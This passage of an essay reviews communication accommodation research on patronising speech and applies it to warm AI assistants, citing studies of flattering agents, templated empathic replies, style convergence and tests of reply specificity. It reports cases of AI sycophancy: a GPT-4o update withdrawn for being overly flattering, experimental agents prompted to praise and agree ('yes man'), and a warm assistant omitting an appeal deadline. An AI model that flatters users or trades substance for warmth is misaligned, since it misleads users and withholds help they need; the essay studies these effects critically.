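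Observers also react badly to patronising speech. Harwood, Ryan and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluations of patronizing speech and three response styles in a non‐service‐providing context*, note that earlier studies had found this, and that observers also judge the older person by how she responds. If she answers assertively, for instance, they think she is more competent. For their own study, Harwood and colleagues asked 162 undergraduates to evaluate such encounters. Students' opinions can show that patronising speech affects how others see an older person, but they are a poor substitute for asking older people themselves.

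Linnda Caporael and her colleagues studied residents of care institutions, where some nurses used baby talk with residents regardless of their abilities. According to Giles and colleagues' summary, residents who could look after themselves found it demeaning and irritating, but those with much lower abilities found it nurturing. So neither requiring baby talk nor banning it would suit both groups. The nurses could presumably tell the groups apart, but they still talked to many residents the same way.

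This kind of speech may harm even people who welcome it. Giles and Ogay warn that it could encourage them to be dependent and passive. Giles describes two models of how this might happen. A carer assumes that an older person is incompetent and talks to her accordingly, which gives her few chances to show otherwise. If enough people do this, she may come to believe that she can't manage and begin to act like it, which could affect her mental and physical health. Each step is plausible, but the evidence that people find patronising speech demeaning doesn't show that it makes them decline.

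People with disabilities make similar complaints. Giles and Ogay report that one of the remarks Susan Fox and Giles collected was "it's nice that you people get out of the house". The remark is friendly in its way, but the speaker could say it to any disabled person, much as an assistant could give the same generic warm reply to any user with a problem.

Patronising speech persists partly because recipients often let it pass. Giles explains that ignoring it makes an older person seem warm and agreeable, while objecting, especially angrily, can make her seem less so. But if she ignores it, the speaker has no reason to change. Users who dislike an assistant's manner may likewise ask their next question without commenting on it. Instructions to stop don't always work. Giles and colleagues cite a study in which home-care assistants used patronising speech even though their training vigorously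 discouraged it.

Over-accommodation also occurs between working adults. Researchers in Australia asked 216 supervisors and 142 subordinates to write down the best and worst things they might say to each other in various situations. In Giles and Ogay's account, the supervisors' worst examples were overly familiar. Over-accommodation may not be the most common problem, however. In a 2012 study by Jessica Gasiorek and Giles, 90 percent of the poorly adjusted communication that college students reported from their own experience was under-accommodation, in which speakers adjust too little. Many chatbot users may also object mostly to too little adjustment.

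### The motives people infer

When people feel that someone has talked to them in the wrong way, they often try to work out why. Gasiorek and Giles studied the effects of these inferences in experiments published in 2012 and 2015. As Giles summarizes the results, the motive listeners inferred predicted how they judged both the speaker and what the speaker said. They were less critical of ill-fitting speech if they thought it was unintentional or a poor attempt to help, and more critical if they thought the speaker wanted to hurt them or seem superior.

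This could happen in two ways. A listener might think "that was patronising, but he meant well" and forgive the speaker while still disliking the words. Or her belief that he meant well might stop the words from seeming patronising at all. The 2015 paper favours the second idea, that inferred motive works like a lens:

words → inferred motive → perceived fit → judgement of the speaker

People who attributed a worse motive to the same behaviour also saw it as less well adjusted to them. If that is right, "You've got this!" could be over-accommodation from a colleague you distrust and ordinary encouragement from a friend.

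The motives listeners infer also matter for what they do next. In a 2013 study that Giles describes, people who attributed a negative motive to an under-accommodating speaker were more likely to end the conversation or show displeasure without words, and less likely to ignore the problem or play along. In a later study, Gasiorek asked people to recall a conversation that had gone badly. Those she told to take the other person's point of view rated that person's communication as more accommodative. Giles cautions that this is a single study, but it suggests that people judge a speaker more generously when they try to imagine what the speaker was thinking. It isn't obvious what the equivalent of taking the speaker's point of view would be with a chatbot.

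Listeners also seem to judge a speaker's motives less generously when mistakes are repeated. In *The Effects of Accumulated Underaccommodation on Perceptions of Underaccommodative Communication and Speakers*, 179 people completed three map tasks using directions that left out necessary information. As the bad directions accumulated, people inferred less positive motives for them. These speakers said too little, so the study doesn't show that people grow suspicious of repeated warmth. But a user might see one misplaced "I'm here for you" as clumsy kindness and the fifth as a sales technique.

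### What a user can suppose about an assistant

Giles and Ogay say that people explain why a speaker converged or didn't by considering at least the speaker's ability, the effort involved and any outside pressure. In his 1979 essay, Giles borrows an illustration from the psychologist Fritz Heider, who imagined watching somebody row across a stream. How much credit you give the rower depends on how well she can row, how hard she is trying and the direction of the wind and current.

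By these standards a warm assistant earns little credit. It produces caring phrases with no visible effort, whereas the French-Canadian student won his listeners over by struggling. There is also outside pressure, because a company decided that the assistant should be warm. In a follow-up to the Canadian experiment, Lise Simard, Donald Taylor and Giles found that listeners felt very favourable towards a speaker who converged if they thought he wanted to break down cultural barriers, but less so if they thought the situation had pushed him into it. By analogy, "I'm really glad you reached out" should please a user less if she thinks a company ordered it.

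The same study found that listeners were less annoyed by a speaker's failure to converge when they attributed it to the situation. Giles describes an American friend who moved to Montreal and couldn't ask for petrol in French. The attendants were kind about it while his car had American number plates. Once he had to switch to Quebec plates, they took him for an English Canadian and found his use of English insulting. Users may make a similar allowance for software. If they don't expect a machine to be glad to hear from them, an assistant may lose little by not saying it is glad.

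Users might suppose that the company made its assistant warm to make a stressful task more pleasant, or to keep them using the product. Companies have sometimes given users reason to suspect the second motive. Sun and Wang (2026) mention in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI acknowledged that optimizing for users' short-term satisfaction had produced supportive but disingenuous replies.

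Still, people often enjoy friendliness they know is part of someone's job. Giles and Ogay cite research showing that a convergent style was important for customers' satisfaction in hotels and similar businesses, and a study of a travel agent in Wales who adjusted her pronunciation to clients of different social backgrounds. Customers must know that such people are paid to be pleasant, but they still seem to like it. However, the travel agent adapted to each client, so her success is better evidence for adjusting warmth to each person than for making an assistant equally warm to everybody.

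Exaggerated friendliness can also succeed if people think well of the motive. After Japan's defeat in the Second World War, Emperor Hirohito travelled the country speaking in a gentle, informal style that often seemed excessive. Giles and Ogay report that the public overwhelmingly approved because they took his manner as a sign of real comradeship and shared hardship. An assistant can be just as informal, but users have less reason to infer comradeship or shared hardship from its manner.

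An experimenter could test the role of motive directly by giving everyone the same warm replies and varying the explanation for them. One group might read that the company made the assistant friendly because people had said they found it intimidating, another that it did so to increase the time people spent on the app, and a third might get no explanation. If inferred motive works as Gasiorek and Giles suggest, users given the commercial explanation should think less of the company and also find the same replies less fitting.

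### Tests with machines

Craig, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Can you repeat that again?*, applied the theory to voice assistants. They had people imagine a first conversation with an assistant that adjusted how it communicated too much or too little, and examined how people's assessments related to whether they thought the adjustment was appropriate. That focus suits a theory in which the listener's judgement defines the mistake. But imagining a conversation is quite different from having one, especially if the irritation comes from hearing the same warm phrase repeatedly.

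Sun and Wang had 224 Americans chat about driverless cars with an agent built on GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. Half the participants got a complimentary agent, whose prompt asked for a warm, encouraging tone and phrases such as "That's an excellent point!" The rest got a neutral agent that avoided emotion and praise. Within each half, some agents adapted to the participant's opinion, stressing only the benefits of driverless cars to supporters and only the risks to sceptics, while others kept presenting both sides.

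Afterwards, participants rated how authentic the agent seemed. They said how far its responses felt artificial, how far its messages seemed insincere, and whether it was "pretending something just to please its users". The researchers reversed the scores so that higher numbers meant more authentic. The last statement is about an inferred motive, which makes the results particularly relevant here:

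| Agent's manner | Adapted to the user's opinion | Kept a balanced view |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

When the agent agreed with people, the complimentary version scored 0.54 points lower than the neutral one on the seven-point scale. When it kept a balanced view, the complimentary version scored 0.32 points higher. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

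(3.55 − 4.09) − (4.03 − 3.71) = −0.86

The effect was statistically significant (p = 0.033) but explained little of the variation. Each average has a standard error of about 0.2, so a comparison between any two cells is much less certain than the overall pattern.

So praise seemed fake only when it came with agreement, perhaps because people began to wonder what the agent was after. Sun and Wang had suggested that users might start to see a strategy behind friendly signals as they add up. Twenty-six participants who met the complimentary, adaptive agent expressed scepticism about it in their comments. One called it "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a "yes man". By contrast, one man's agent had been prompted to agree with him and did so in a neutral tone. He didn't think it was programmed to agree, and concluded that he was making good points.

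The adaptive agents' replies depended on what each person had said, yet the complimentary version seemed less authentic than the balanced one, which complicates the idea that contingency makes warmth sincere. Repeating a user's opinion shows that the agent registered it, but does little to show that it took her situation into account. One participant complained that the agent agreed with everything she said without adding much information. But several people who got both praise and a balanced view liked being acknowledged and then given something new to think about.

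The results for trust were mixed. Combining praise with agreement made the agent seem less authentic, which went with lower trust. The researchers estimated this indirect effect at −0.16 for trust in the agent's competence and −0.14 for emotional trust, but they did not test the interaction on trust itself. But praise also made the agent seem more like a social presence (4.10 against 3.56), which went with greater trust in its competence (by 0.16) and greater emotional trust (by 0.27). The measure of emotional trust includes whether the agent would "respond caringly" to the user's concerns, so some of the benefit was close to perceived responsiveness. The researchers varied the agent's behaviour but only measured authenticity and social presence, so neither estimate shows that changing those perceptions would change trust.

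The two manners may also not have seemed very different to participants. In a pretest, participants rated the complimentary agent 0.70 points higher than the neutral one on words such as "warm", "friendly" and "encouraging". In the main experiment the gap was only 0.16 points (4.97 against 4.81), so the neutral agent must have seemed fairly friendly too. The neutral prompt also made the agent more formal, as Sun and Wang acknowledge, and formality could have affected how sincere its agreement seemed. Agreeing with someone about driverless cars is also quite different from helping her shorten a report. The experiment is reasonable evidence that users judge warmth partly by what they think it is for, but it doesn't show that warm wording alone makes an assistant seem less authentic.

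### Whether a theory about people applies

One fair objection is that researchers developed accommodation theory to explain speakers who have intentions and belong to groups. Gallois and colleagues explain convergence by a desire to be liked, and divergence largely by a desire to set one's own group apart, as with the Welsh learners, who had a language to defend. A chatbot has no group of its own, and it is unclear at best whether it wants anyone's approval, so there is little reason to expect these explanations to account for how it writes.

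Over-accommodation depends on how the listener perceives the speaker's adjustments, and an assistant's listener is still a person. Fowler and colleagues distinguish research on how speakers adjust from research on how people evaluate the result, and only the second is needed here. Measuring how closely a language model matches its users' style wouldn't show whether they found the match appropriate. A user can feel that an assistant is talking down to her without believing that it looks down on her, much as someone can find a recorded announcement condescending.

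This answers the objection for over- and under-accommodation, but less completely for inferred motive. People know a good deal about why other people are kind to them, but they might imagine that an assistant has motives of its own, think only of the company's, or decide that there is no motive. Sun and Wang's participants evidently suspected an agent of insincerity, but they may not have judged it as they would have judged a person. Giles notes that people are more likely to attribute bad motives to outsiders than to members of their own group, and some users may well see AI as an outsider. Others may be more forgiving of a program than of a condescending nurse, because the program isn't hiding contempt for them.

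### Measuring whether speech fits

Researchers have measured accommodation so inconsistently that their results are hard to compare. Fowler and colleagues contrast two studies as an example. One measured how much speakers changed their number of words, interruptions, pauses and laughs depending on their partner's sex. In the other, grandchildren reported whether a grandparent had been respectful, complimentary, affectionate, attentive and supportive, and had shared personal thoughts and feelings. By the second measure, a warm assistant would count as accommodating almost by definition, even if the user found the affection unwelcome.

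To correct this, they gathered about 500 statements from earlier research, reduced them to 90 and gave them to 416 people, who each used them to describe how someone they knew communicated, such as a supervisor, a friend or a health professional. The final questionnaire has 62 statements. Some are about what the speaker does, for example whether they "tried to match my style of communication", and others about whether the listener found the communication well or badly adjusted. Fowler and colleagues found the same basic structure in two further samples, of 398 and 356 people.

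The new questionnaire is a clear improvement, but it would need some changes before it could test instructed warmth. The researchers meant to measure motives separately from how well the communication fitted, but people's answers about the two were so similar that the researchers combined them. One score now covers both "had good intentions" and "adjusted their communication appropriately". Similar answers are what one would expect if the motives listeners infer affect how well they think the communication fits, but the combined score can't be used to test whether they do.

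The statements about badly adjusted communication also form a single score. They include "were condescending" and "spoke to me like I needed handling with kid gloves", which describe typical over-accommodation, and "acted like my feelings weren't valid", which could describe a speaker who was too cold. None of them covers whether the speaker gave too little information. Fowler and colleagues also found that statements about a conversation's content belonged together with statements about its manner, so people may not separate the two when they think about somebody they know. A user judging one reply from an assistant might find them easier to separate. It would make sense to ask her whether the tone was warmer than she wanted, whether the reply gave her less help than she needed, and why she thinks the assistant wrote that way.

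## How a standing instruction makes warmth uniform

A warm system prompt stays in front of the model for the whole conversation. Each time the user writes, the model generates its reply from probabilities that depend on both the prompt and the conversation so far:

P(reply | instruction, conversation)

A standing instruction stays the same as the conversation changes from turn to turn and user to user. If the instruction alone makes a reassuring opening more likely, that opening will tend to appear everywhere, including in answers about spreadsheet formulas.

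A stock phrase is the safest way for a model to comply, though it could still be supportive in a different way each time. A specific reply such as "Thursday night is taken" could be wrong, because the recital might finish by six. "I'm really glad you reached out" satisfies the same instruction and is safe in almost any conversation.

Researchers met a cruder version of this problem years ago. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, pointed out that the conversation models of the time tended to produce safe, commonplace replies such as "I don't know" whatever the input. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) puts this down to training. Such replies are common in conversational data, so a model that learns to predict likely replies gives them a high probability after most questions. The reverse doesn't hold, because nobody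 who saw only "I don't know" could guess what the question had been. Both works propose training or choosing replies by mutual information, which in its simplest form scores a reply by how much likelier it is after this message than in general:

score = log [P(reply | message) / P(reply)]

A reply that is equally likely after every message scores zero, however pleasant it is.

Today's assistants seldom fall back on "I don't know" and usually address the question, but a caring phrase that suits any message has the advantage "I don't know" once had. This is an inference from how models work. It needs checking, because no published study appears to have counted how often the same assistant repeats its caring phrases with and without a warmth instruction.

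### What a repeated phrase can tell the user

A phrase that appears in every reply can't tell the user whether the assistant understood this particular message. A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that before reading a reply, a user thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the assistant has understood her. She then sees a phrase and updates her belief by Bayes' rule:

P(understood | phrase) = P(phrase | understood) × P(understood) / P(phrase)

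| What she reads | Chance of it if the assistant understood | Chance of it if it didn't | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds like so much to carry", from an assistant that always writes it | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| The same words, from an assistant that writes them selectively | 30% | 10% | 82% |
| "Thursday night is taken" | 50% | 2% | 97% |

A warm phrase from an assistant that is always warm doesn't change her belief, while the same words from a selectively warm assistant strengthen it. Whether the phrase is informative therefore depends on how the assistant behaves on other occasions, which she can't see in a single reply.

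A new user doesn't know how often an assistant uses a particular phrase. She will probably go by what she knows of people, who rarely say "That sounds like so much to carry" unless somebody has told them something hard. So the phrase may work quite well the first time, then lose its effect as she sees it again after messages that didn't call for it. If so, experiments with one short exchange will tend to overestimate the benefit of instructed warmth.

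The example covers only understanding, which is one part of perceived responsiveness. A user may still enjoy a friendly phrase that gives her no information, just as most people would rather hear "have a nice day" than nothing.

### Hollow replies without a warmth instruction

Models can sound uniform without anyone telling them to be warm. In the first of two studies in *MATE*, by Hong and colleagues, 29 people answered 33 increasingly personal questions. An early question was whom they would like as a dinner guest, and a late one was what they would most regret not having told somebody if they died that evening. GPT-4o answered the same questions about itself and responded to their answers. Its system prompt included instructions to match the depth of the conversation and keep to an assigned personality, but none to be warm.

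Participants often complained anyway that the model agreed with whatever they said and sounded stiff and repetitive. One noticed that nearly every reply ended with "Shall we move on to the next question?" In one exchange, a participant wrote about being stuck at home and depressed during the pandemic, then taking a difficult break from university, and now enjoying student clubs. The model replied that it sounded like they had been through a lot, that it was glad about the clubs, and that they could go on to the next question. It responded to the clubs, which were the easier detail, but didn't mention the depression.

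Some of the uniformity is therefore a default trait that a warmth instruction could increase but wouldn't have created. The set-up probably made it worse, since working through a list of 33 questions encourages remarks about the next one. Despite the complaints, people's closeness to the model rose at every stage, presumably because they were telling it more about themselves. It rose more where the stock transitions became rarer (r = −0.39), although that is only a correlation.

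For the second study, with 53 new participants, the researchers had the model criticize and rewrite each draft before anyone saw it. They told it to address the participant as "you", replace full stops with line breaks, and ask no questions about the participant's opinions. It was also to offer advice or empathy only when the participant's worry fitted its assigned personality.

The tone became much more natural. The average score for informal markers, such as emoticons, rose from 0.24 to 1.09, and the score for formal ones fell from 1.32 to almost nothing. But expressions of agreement also rose, by 98 percent when the model's personality matched the participant's and by 25 percent when the researchers had given it the opposite personality. Most participants with a matched model found it too positive or agreeable, which hardly anyone had said in the first study.

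Hong and colleagues suggest that the instruction about empathy was the cause. Most of a participant's worries would fit a model given the same personality, so it would offer empathy more often. This is plausible, but the percentages overstate how agreeable the matched model was. In the second study both groups had the same agreement score, 0.20. The matched group's score had risen further because it had been lower in the first study (0.10 against 0.16). The amount of agreement therefore can't explain why the complaints came mainly from people with a matched model. Perhaps agreement feels emptier when it comes from a model that seems to be a copy of you.

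Some of the measured rise may also come from the counting method. The researchers searched for a list of Korean words, several of them casual forms, such as *nado* ("me too") instead of the polite *jeodo*. A model that switched to casual speech would therefore score higher even if it agreed no more often. The rise is probably real, because human annotators who ignored the list found agreement in 70 percent of sampled replies from the second study and 44 percent from the first. But the researchers had deliberately filled that sample with replies containing the features they were studying, and the annotators often disagreed about what counted as agreement.

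### Calibration

Hong and colleagues conclude that developers should calibrate empathy instead of trying to maximize it. They use "calibration" to mean consistency between how much the user has disclosed, the assistant's persona in relation to that user, and how the assistant responds. The response has three parts (tone, degree of agreement and specificity), and each can go wrong while the others improve. This is roughly what happened when the rewriting step made the model sound more natural but also more insincere.

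This is more useful than a single scale from cold to warm because it explains how a developer could fix one complaint and cause another. It also differs from over-accommodation, which depends on what the listener wants, because it depends partly on what the user has said. But it is hard to apply precisely. In the researchers' example of a well-calibrated reply, a participant who has no time to enjoy things is told that finding time is hard when you're busy and that even a short break might help. That reply fits the message and doesn't overdo the sympathy, but it would suit almost any busy student.

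Automatic scoring may not help much either. The established empathy measure that couldn't distinguish hollow conversations from fitting ones gave them median overall scores of 0.303 and 0.313. It rates each reply separately for emotional reaction, interpretation and exploration, so a stock phrase would score about the same on its tenth appearance as on its first. The comparison was also a somewhat limited test of the measure. Exploration includes asking about the other person's experience, but the rewriting instructions had restricted questions, so both groups scored close to zero on it. The scores were also based on English translations of Korean conversations.

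### A template that readers like

Replies can also repeat the same order of parts, even when the words change. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) identified ten "tactics" that people use to express empathy in writing, such as paraphrasing what somebody said, validating their feelings and giving advice. They then compared replies written in response to Reddit posts seeking support.

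In their first study, three models and 27 people with degrees in psychology or related fields replied to 101 posts. The researchers found that most of the models' replies began with the same sequence, which they wrote as a pattern for searching text:

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

Each letter is a tactic. A reply may open with the writer's own feelings (X), as in "I'm so sorry to hear that". Paraphrasing (P) and validation (V) follow, in any order and at any length. An expression of feeling or an encouraging remark about the person's abilities (E) may come next, and then any mixture of advice (A), information (I) and more paraphrasing. The full template then adds two more rounds, each with some emotional support followed by more advice. A shorter sequence also counts as a match if it accounts for the whole reply.

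The researchers developed the template on the first study's replies, so they tested it on a second set. This had replies to 1,000 posts from newer versions of the models, and popular comments that Reddit users had written on the same posts:

| Writers | Replies that match the template | Average share of a matching reply that the template covers |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, first study | 83–90% | 85–92% |
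| People with psychology training | 40% | 82% |
| Three newer models, second study | 60–83% | 81–91% |
| Reddit users | 6% | 90% |

The difference between models and people is large, but the template is quite permissive, because it allows many orders and covers seven of the ten tactics. The models used the other three (asking questions, offering personal help and describing a similar experience of one's own) much less than people did. In the first study, no model described an experience of its own, whereas 68 percent of the Reddit comments included one. That alone probably explains much of why so few comments matched the template.

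The researchers gave every model in these studies a kind of warmth instruction, telling it that it was a peer supporter and should write an "appropriate and empathic response" of 100 to 150 words. The replies under this fixed request for empathy were structurally alike, but the researchers didn't test the same models with a neutral prompt, so we don't know how much of the similarity the request caused.

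Five hundred raters, who didn't know who had written each reply, gave the three models' replies in the first study between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy on a five-point scale, and the human replies 3.71. So a predictable structure doesn't prevent a reply from seeming empathic. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the structure may even be why the models' replies score well, because the models have learned an effective way to respond.

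A reply can follow the template and still depend on what the user said. The researchers warn against comparing these replies to an automated voicemail message, since a paraphrase requires something to paraphrase. The fitted warm reply to the user with the Friday deadline follows the template closely. It begins with a paraphrase ("Thursday night is taken"), gives advice and ends with a kind wish. The generic warm reply might not match at all, because it puts both an expression of feeling and a compliment before the advice, where the template allows only one. The template therefore measures how predictable a reply's structure is, and a separate test is needed to measure whether the reply depends on what the user said.

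### One reader and many replies

Each rater saw four to eight replies, at least one of them written by a person, and all of them addressed somebody else's problem. To a rater, a paraphrase followed by reassurance and advice looks like good listening. A regular user gets the same sequence when she describes a bad day at work, asks about her visa and mentions a burnt dinner. By then she can predict, before describing her feelings, that the reply will validate them, so the validation tells her little.

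Gueorguieva and colleagues expect the pattern to become noticeable after several interactions, but they didn't test this. The ratings in their study suggest that it takes more than a handful of replies to put people off, at least when human replies are mixed in. But participants in Hong and colleagues' first study complained of repetition they had noticed within a single session of about 45 minutes. Those replies repeated actual phrases, though, which are easier to notice than a repeated sequence of tactics.

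A regular user might not mind the repetition. Letters routinely begin with "Dear" and end with "Kind regards" without making anyone feel misunderstood. Over weeks, users may get used to an assistant's opening sympathy in the same way and skip to the advice. But then a developer who added the sympathy to make people feel understood would have gained little except longer replies. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could also learn a user's preferences and vary its approach, a possibility that Gueorguieva and colleagues raise. Developers can't tell from ratings of single replies, which they also use as training data, whether the tenth reply works as well as the first.

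### Copying a user's style

Evidence that models adapt a great deal to their users seems to conflict with the idea that they treat everyone alike. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 models take over one speaker's part in existing conversations from film scripts, radio interviews and everyday dialogues. They compared each model's line with the line it replaced and with a random line from the same collection. In 62.5 percent of the 48 combinations of model and collection, the models matched the length of the previous turn significantly more closely than the human speakers had. In 79.2 percent, they reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words.

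Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, found something similar in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, across eight languages. For any feature of language, such as a particular noun, the measure is

convergence = P(reply has the feature | previous message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

In English, a common noun in the user's message raised the chance of that noun in ChatGPT's reply by about 44 percentage points above its usual rate. A noun in ChatGPT's message raised the chance of it in the user's reply by 14 points, and the rise in conversations between people was 10 to 13. ChatGPT also converged about twice as much as its users did on function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions.

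A caring phrase that appears in every reply scores 1 − 1 = 0 on this measure. An assistant can therefore copy its user's vocabulary closely and still begin every reply with the same reassurance, so the two findings don't conflict. Constant habits can also make a model look less adaptive. Blevins and colleagues found that instruction-trained models generally converged less than models without that training. For conjunctions, the reason seems to have been overuse. In 47 percent of its turns, the largest instruction-trained Gemma model used more conjunctions than the human speaker had, whatever the previous speaker had done. A standing warmth instruction could have a similar effect on friendly wording, but neither study tested one.

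In 1,319 longer WildChat conversations, GPT-4o adapted most to the user's style in its first reply and didn't move any closer as it learned more about them. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, measured how similar each reply's mix of function words was to the user's last message, and subtracted its similarity to a random message from somebody else's conversation. The difference was 0.171 for the model's first reply, then fell to about 0.068 and stayed there for the next ten. Over those ten turns, the model still adapted 1.8 times as strongly as the users did, though users gradually moved closer to its use of "I" and "you".

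People often match each other's style because they want approval, but Blevins and colleagues doubt that models do it for social reasons. They think models more likely do it because they learn from complete documents, often by a single author, in which the style stays consistent. A model that continues a text in the same style will look as if it is accommodating the user.

Copying someone's style is also different from answering what they said. The user with the Friday deadline might write in short sentences full of "I" and "my". An assistant could match her style without noticing that the recital leaves her one evening fewer, or fit its advice to her week in a very different style. Noun convergence is closer to content, since an answer about a report has to mention the report, and this may partly explain why ChatGPT's figure is so high. It can't be the full explanation, because in another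 collection that Blevins studied, people giving technical help repeated nouns no more than the people they were helping.

### Would the reply suit somebody else?

One way to test whether a reply depends on what the user said is to imagine sending it to someone else. Researchers have used versions of this test for some time. For *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), which introduced Google's chatbot Meena, human judges decided whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. They also judged a deliberately bland chatbot, GenericBot, which answered "Do I look nerdy?" with "I don't know". They marked that reply as sensible but not specific. *A Multilingual African Embedding for FAQ Chatbots* (2021) uses the same test and gives the example of a user who asks how to protect themselves from covid-19 and is told "Be safe". This reply is kind, but it fails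 because it could be used in many contexts, so a pleasant reply can fail in the same way as an indifferent one.

Researchers now often have a language model judge whether a reply is specific to its context. One prompt in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives the model a conversation and a reply and requests a yes-or-no answer. This method is inexpensive, but the paper is about how much such verdicts change when the prompt is reworded, so it would be wise to try several wordings. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how specific the reply is.

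Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Conversational Uptake*, turned the swap test into a formula. They were studying uptake, which is when a speaker builds on what the other person has said, in conversations between teachers and pupils. They trained a language model on 259,000 exchanges, pairing each pupil's remark with the teacher's real reply and with three random ones, so that it learned to tell them apart. Let *p*(*t*, *s*) be the probability it gives that *t* is the real reply to the remark *s*, and let *t*′ be a random reply. The score is then

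dependence(*t*, *s*) = log 2 + ½ [log *p*(*t*, *s*) + average of log(1 − *p*(*t*′, *s*))]

(The paper prints a minus sign before the ½, apparently by mistake.) If real and random replies are indistinguishable, every probability is ½ and the score is zero. If the model always tells them apart with certainty, the score is at its maximum, log 2 (about 0.69). With invented probabilities of 0.95 for the real reply and 0.10 for each random one, the score would be about 0.61.

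The team also had teachers and trained classroom observers rate 2,246 exchanges for how well the teacher followed what the pupil said. When a pupil explained a subtraction and the teacher asked "Why did we take away 10?", the raters scored the uptake as high. When another pupil said that the higher the number, the smaller it is, and the teacher answered "You got it. That's a good thought", they scored the uptake as middling. The praise was friendly and presumably deserved, but it would have suited any correct answer.

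The swap score agreed moderately with these ratings (a correlation of 0.54). Counting how many of the pupil's words the teacher repeated did almost as well (0.52), though the swap score was better at recognizing replies that rephrased a remark or answered a question. The word count worked better when the researchers left out function words, which supports separating content from style. The swap score also correlated with outcomes such as students' satisfaction and the quality of teaching in three datasets. These correlations can't show that greater uptake caused the satisfaction, and pupils in a maths lesson want different things from people using an assistant.

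When the test is used on warm assistants, the swapped messages should come from people with similar requests, such as other users with a long report and a deadline, because matching a reply about a boiler to a message about a boiler is too easy. The advice would also reveal the match even if the warm phrases were the same for everyone, so a researcher should extract the warm sentences and test them separately. "I hope the recital goes well" would pass, but "You've got this!" would do no better than chance.

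Passing the test doesn't prove that an assistant understood the message, since one that mentions the recital but gets the day wrong would score very well. A low score isn't always a fault, either. "I'm so sorry about your father" would suit thousands of people, and few of them would want something more original. But it would suit hardly anyone whose father was well, so it still depends on the message, unlike "I'm really glad you reached out."

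## When warmth takes the place of help

People read only so much of a reply, so a caring phrase that would suit anybody may push out something they would have valued more, such as the answer itself, a question about what they need, or a disagreement with something they said. Any of these would also have shown that the assistant had engaged with the message, so a reply that leaves them out may seem both less helpful and less responsive. The phrase might do no harm if a full answer followed it.

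Branch and Covaci give an example of this in *Who Cares?* (2026). They sent the same requests to two assistants built on GPT-5.2, one instructed to be warm and acknowledge feelings before offering guidance, and the other to be neutral and concise. When a user asked what to do about an unclear rejection letter, both asked to see it. The neutral assistant said it would pick out the reason, the evidence, the deadline and the options for appeal, and offered to draft a request for clarification if the letter gave no reason. The warm one said it was sorry and offered to find the reason and the next step. Its reply was longer (56 words against 43) but didn't mention the deadline, which may be what the user most needed to know. This is only one pair of replies, and the researchers lightly edited them, but it illustrates their worry that in customer service, warmth "may substitute for substantive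 resolution".

The warm assistant had room to address the deadline, so length can't be the whole problem. A model instructed to be supportive may end its reply once it has offered support. It may also avoid questions that could sound like doubt, or disagreement that could sound unkind, even though neither takes much space.

A simple formula shows why displacement is hard to detect. Suppose that a user's rating of a reply rises by *a* for each unit of warmth and by *b* for each unit of useful content, and that each unit of warmth removes *d* units of content. Adding one unit of warmth then changes the rating by

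*a* − *bd*

With invented values of 0.2 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* and 0.6 for *d*, the rating falls by 0.1. The user likes the warmth but still rates the warm reply lower. An experiment that changes both warmth and content can only measure their combined effect, so researchers who want to measure the effect of warmth alone have to keep the content the same.

### An encouraging teammate and a challenging one

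Nixon and colleagues tested two versions of an AI teammate that differed in content, and the supportive version did badly. The 48 students were taking an undergraduate course in learning analytics, and each team chatted for about ten minutes a week. The AI teammate, Alex Ivy, ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and joined in without being asked, taking about 30 percent of the turns. In nine teams it was a "Cognitive Agent", which raised what-if questions when everybody agreed too quickly and asked about people the team had overlooked. In the other eight it was a "Supportive Agent", which invited quiet members to speak and pointed out contributions others had ignored.

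The Supportive Agent sounded much more cheerful than the Cognitive Agent. It scored 83 to the Cognitive Agent's 50 on a measure of positive tone, and used about six exclamation marks per hundred words, while the Cognitive Agent used almost none. But the Supportive Agent asked only about a fifth as many questions. Because it couldn't evaluate ideas, it could welcome a suggestion but not point out problems with it.

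A technical fault spoiled the third of the five sessions, so the main results come from the other four. In each, students rated the Supportive Agent less helpful. The overall gap was very large, about one and a half standard deviations (*g* = 1.57), though with so few teams the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.48 to 2.66. In their spoken reflections, some students called the agent an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man".

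After the first session, the researchers loosened the restrictions on both agents, partly because students felt that the agent contributed little. The gap remained, and Nixon and colleagues think students rated the role itself lower because it withheld help with the task. This is consistent with the finding that ratings were higher in sessions where a team's agent said more (*p* = 0.0005), whereas students' trust in AI before the course did not predict their ratings. If students had mainly been tired of the cheerfulness, more of it should have lowered the ratings. However, the researchers report this trend for all the teams together, so it may be weaker for the Supportive Agent, and an agent that says more doesn't necessarily say anything more useful.

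The teams' ratings of their own collaboration showed a different pattern. After each session, students rated whether team members had combined different ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the Supportive Agent gave lower ratings than the other teams at first and higher ratings by the end (*g* = 1.30 for the difference in trend, *p* = 0.015). The Supportive Agent teams' spoken reflections also came to include more positive emotion words than those of the other teams.

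Encouragement may take a few weeks to draw out quiet members. But the teams may also have bonded over an agent they found useless. The teams that rated the agent least helpful improved the most (*r* = 0.64), although with 17 teams the researchers can't separate this from the difference between the two agents. The three questions about collaboration also had only modest internal consistency (α = 0.64). Students may also have supplied the ideas and objections that the agent left out, and this may have been good for them as a team, but a user alone with an assistant has nobody else to supply them.

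This experiment is therefore weak evidence about warmth. A neutral agent with the same restrictions might have scored just as badly or worse. The experiment also compared the warm agent with one designed to challenge people, not with a default assistant. The students rated how helpful the agent was, not whether it understood or cared about them, so they could have thought it meant well but didn't help.

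### Coaching with and without empathy

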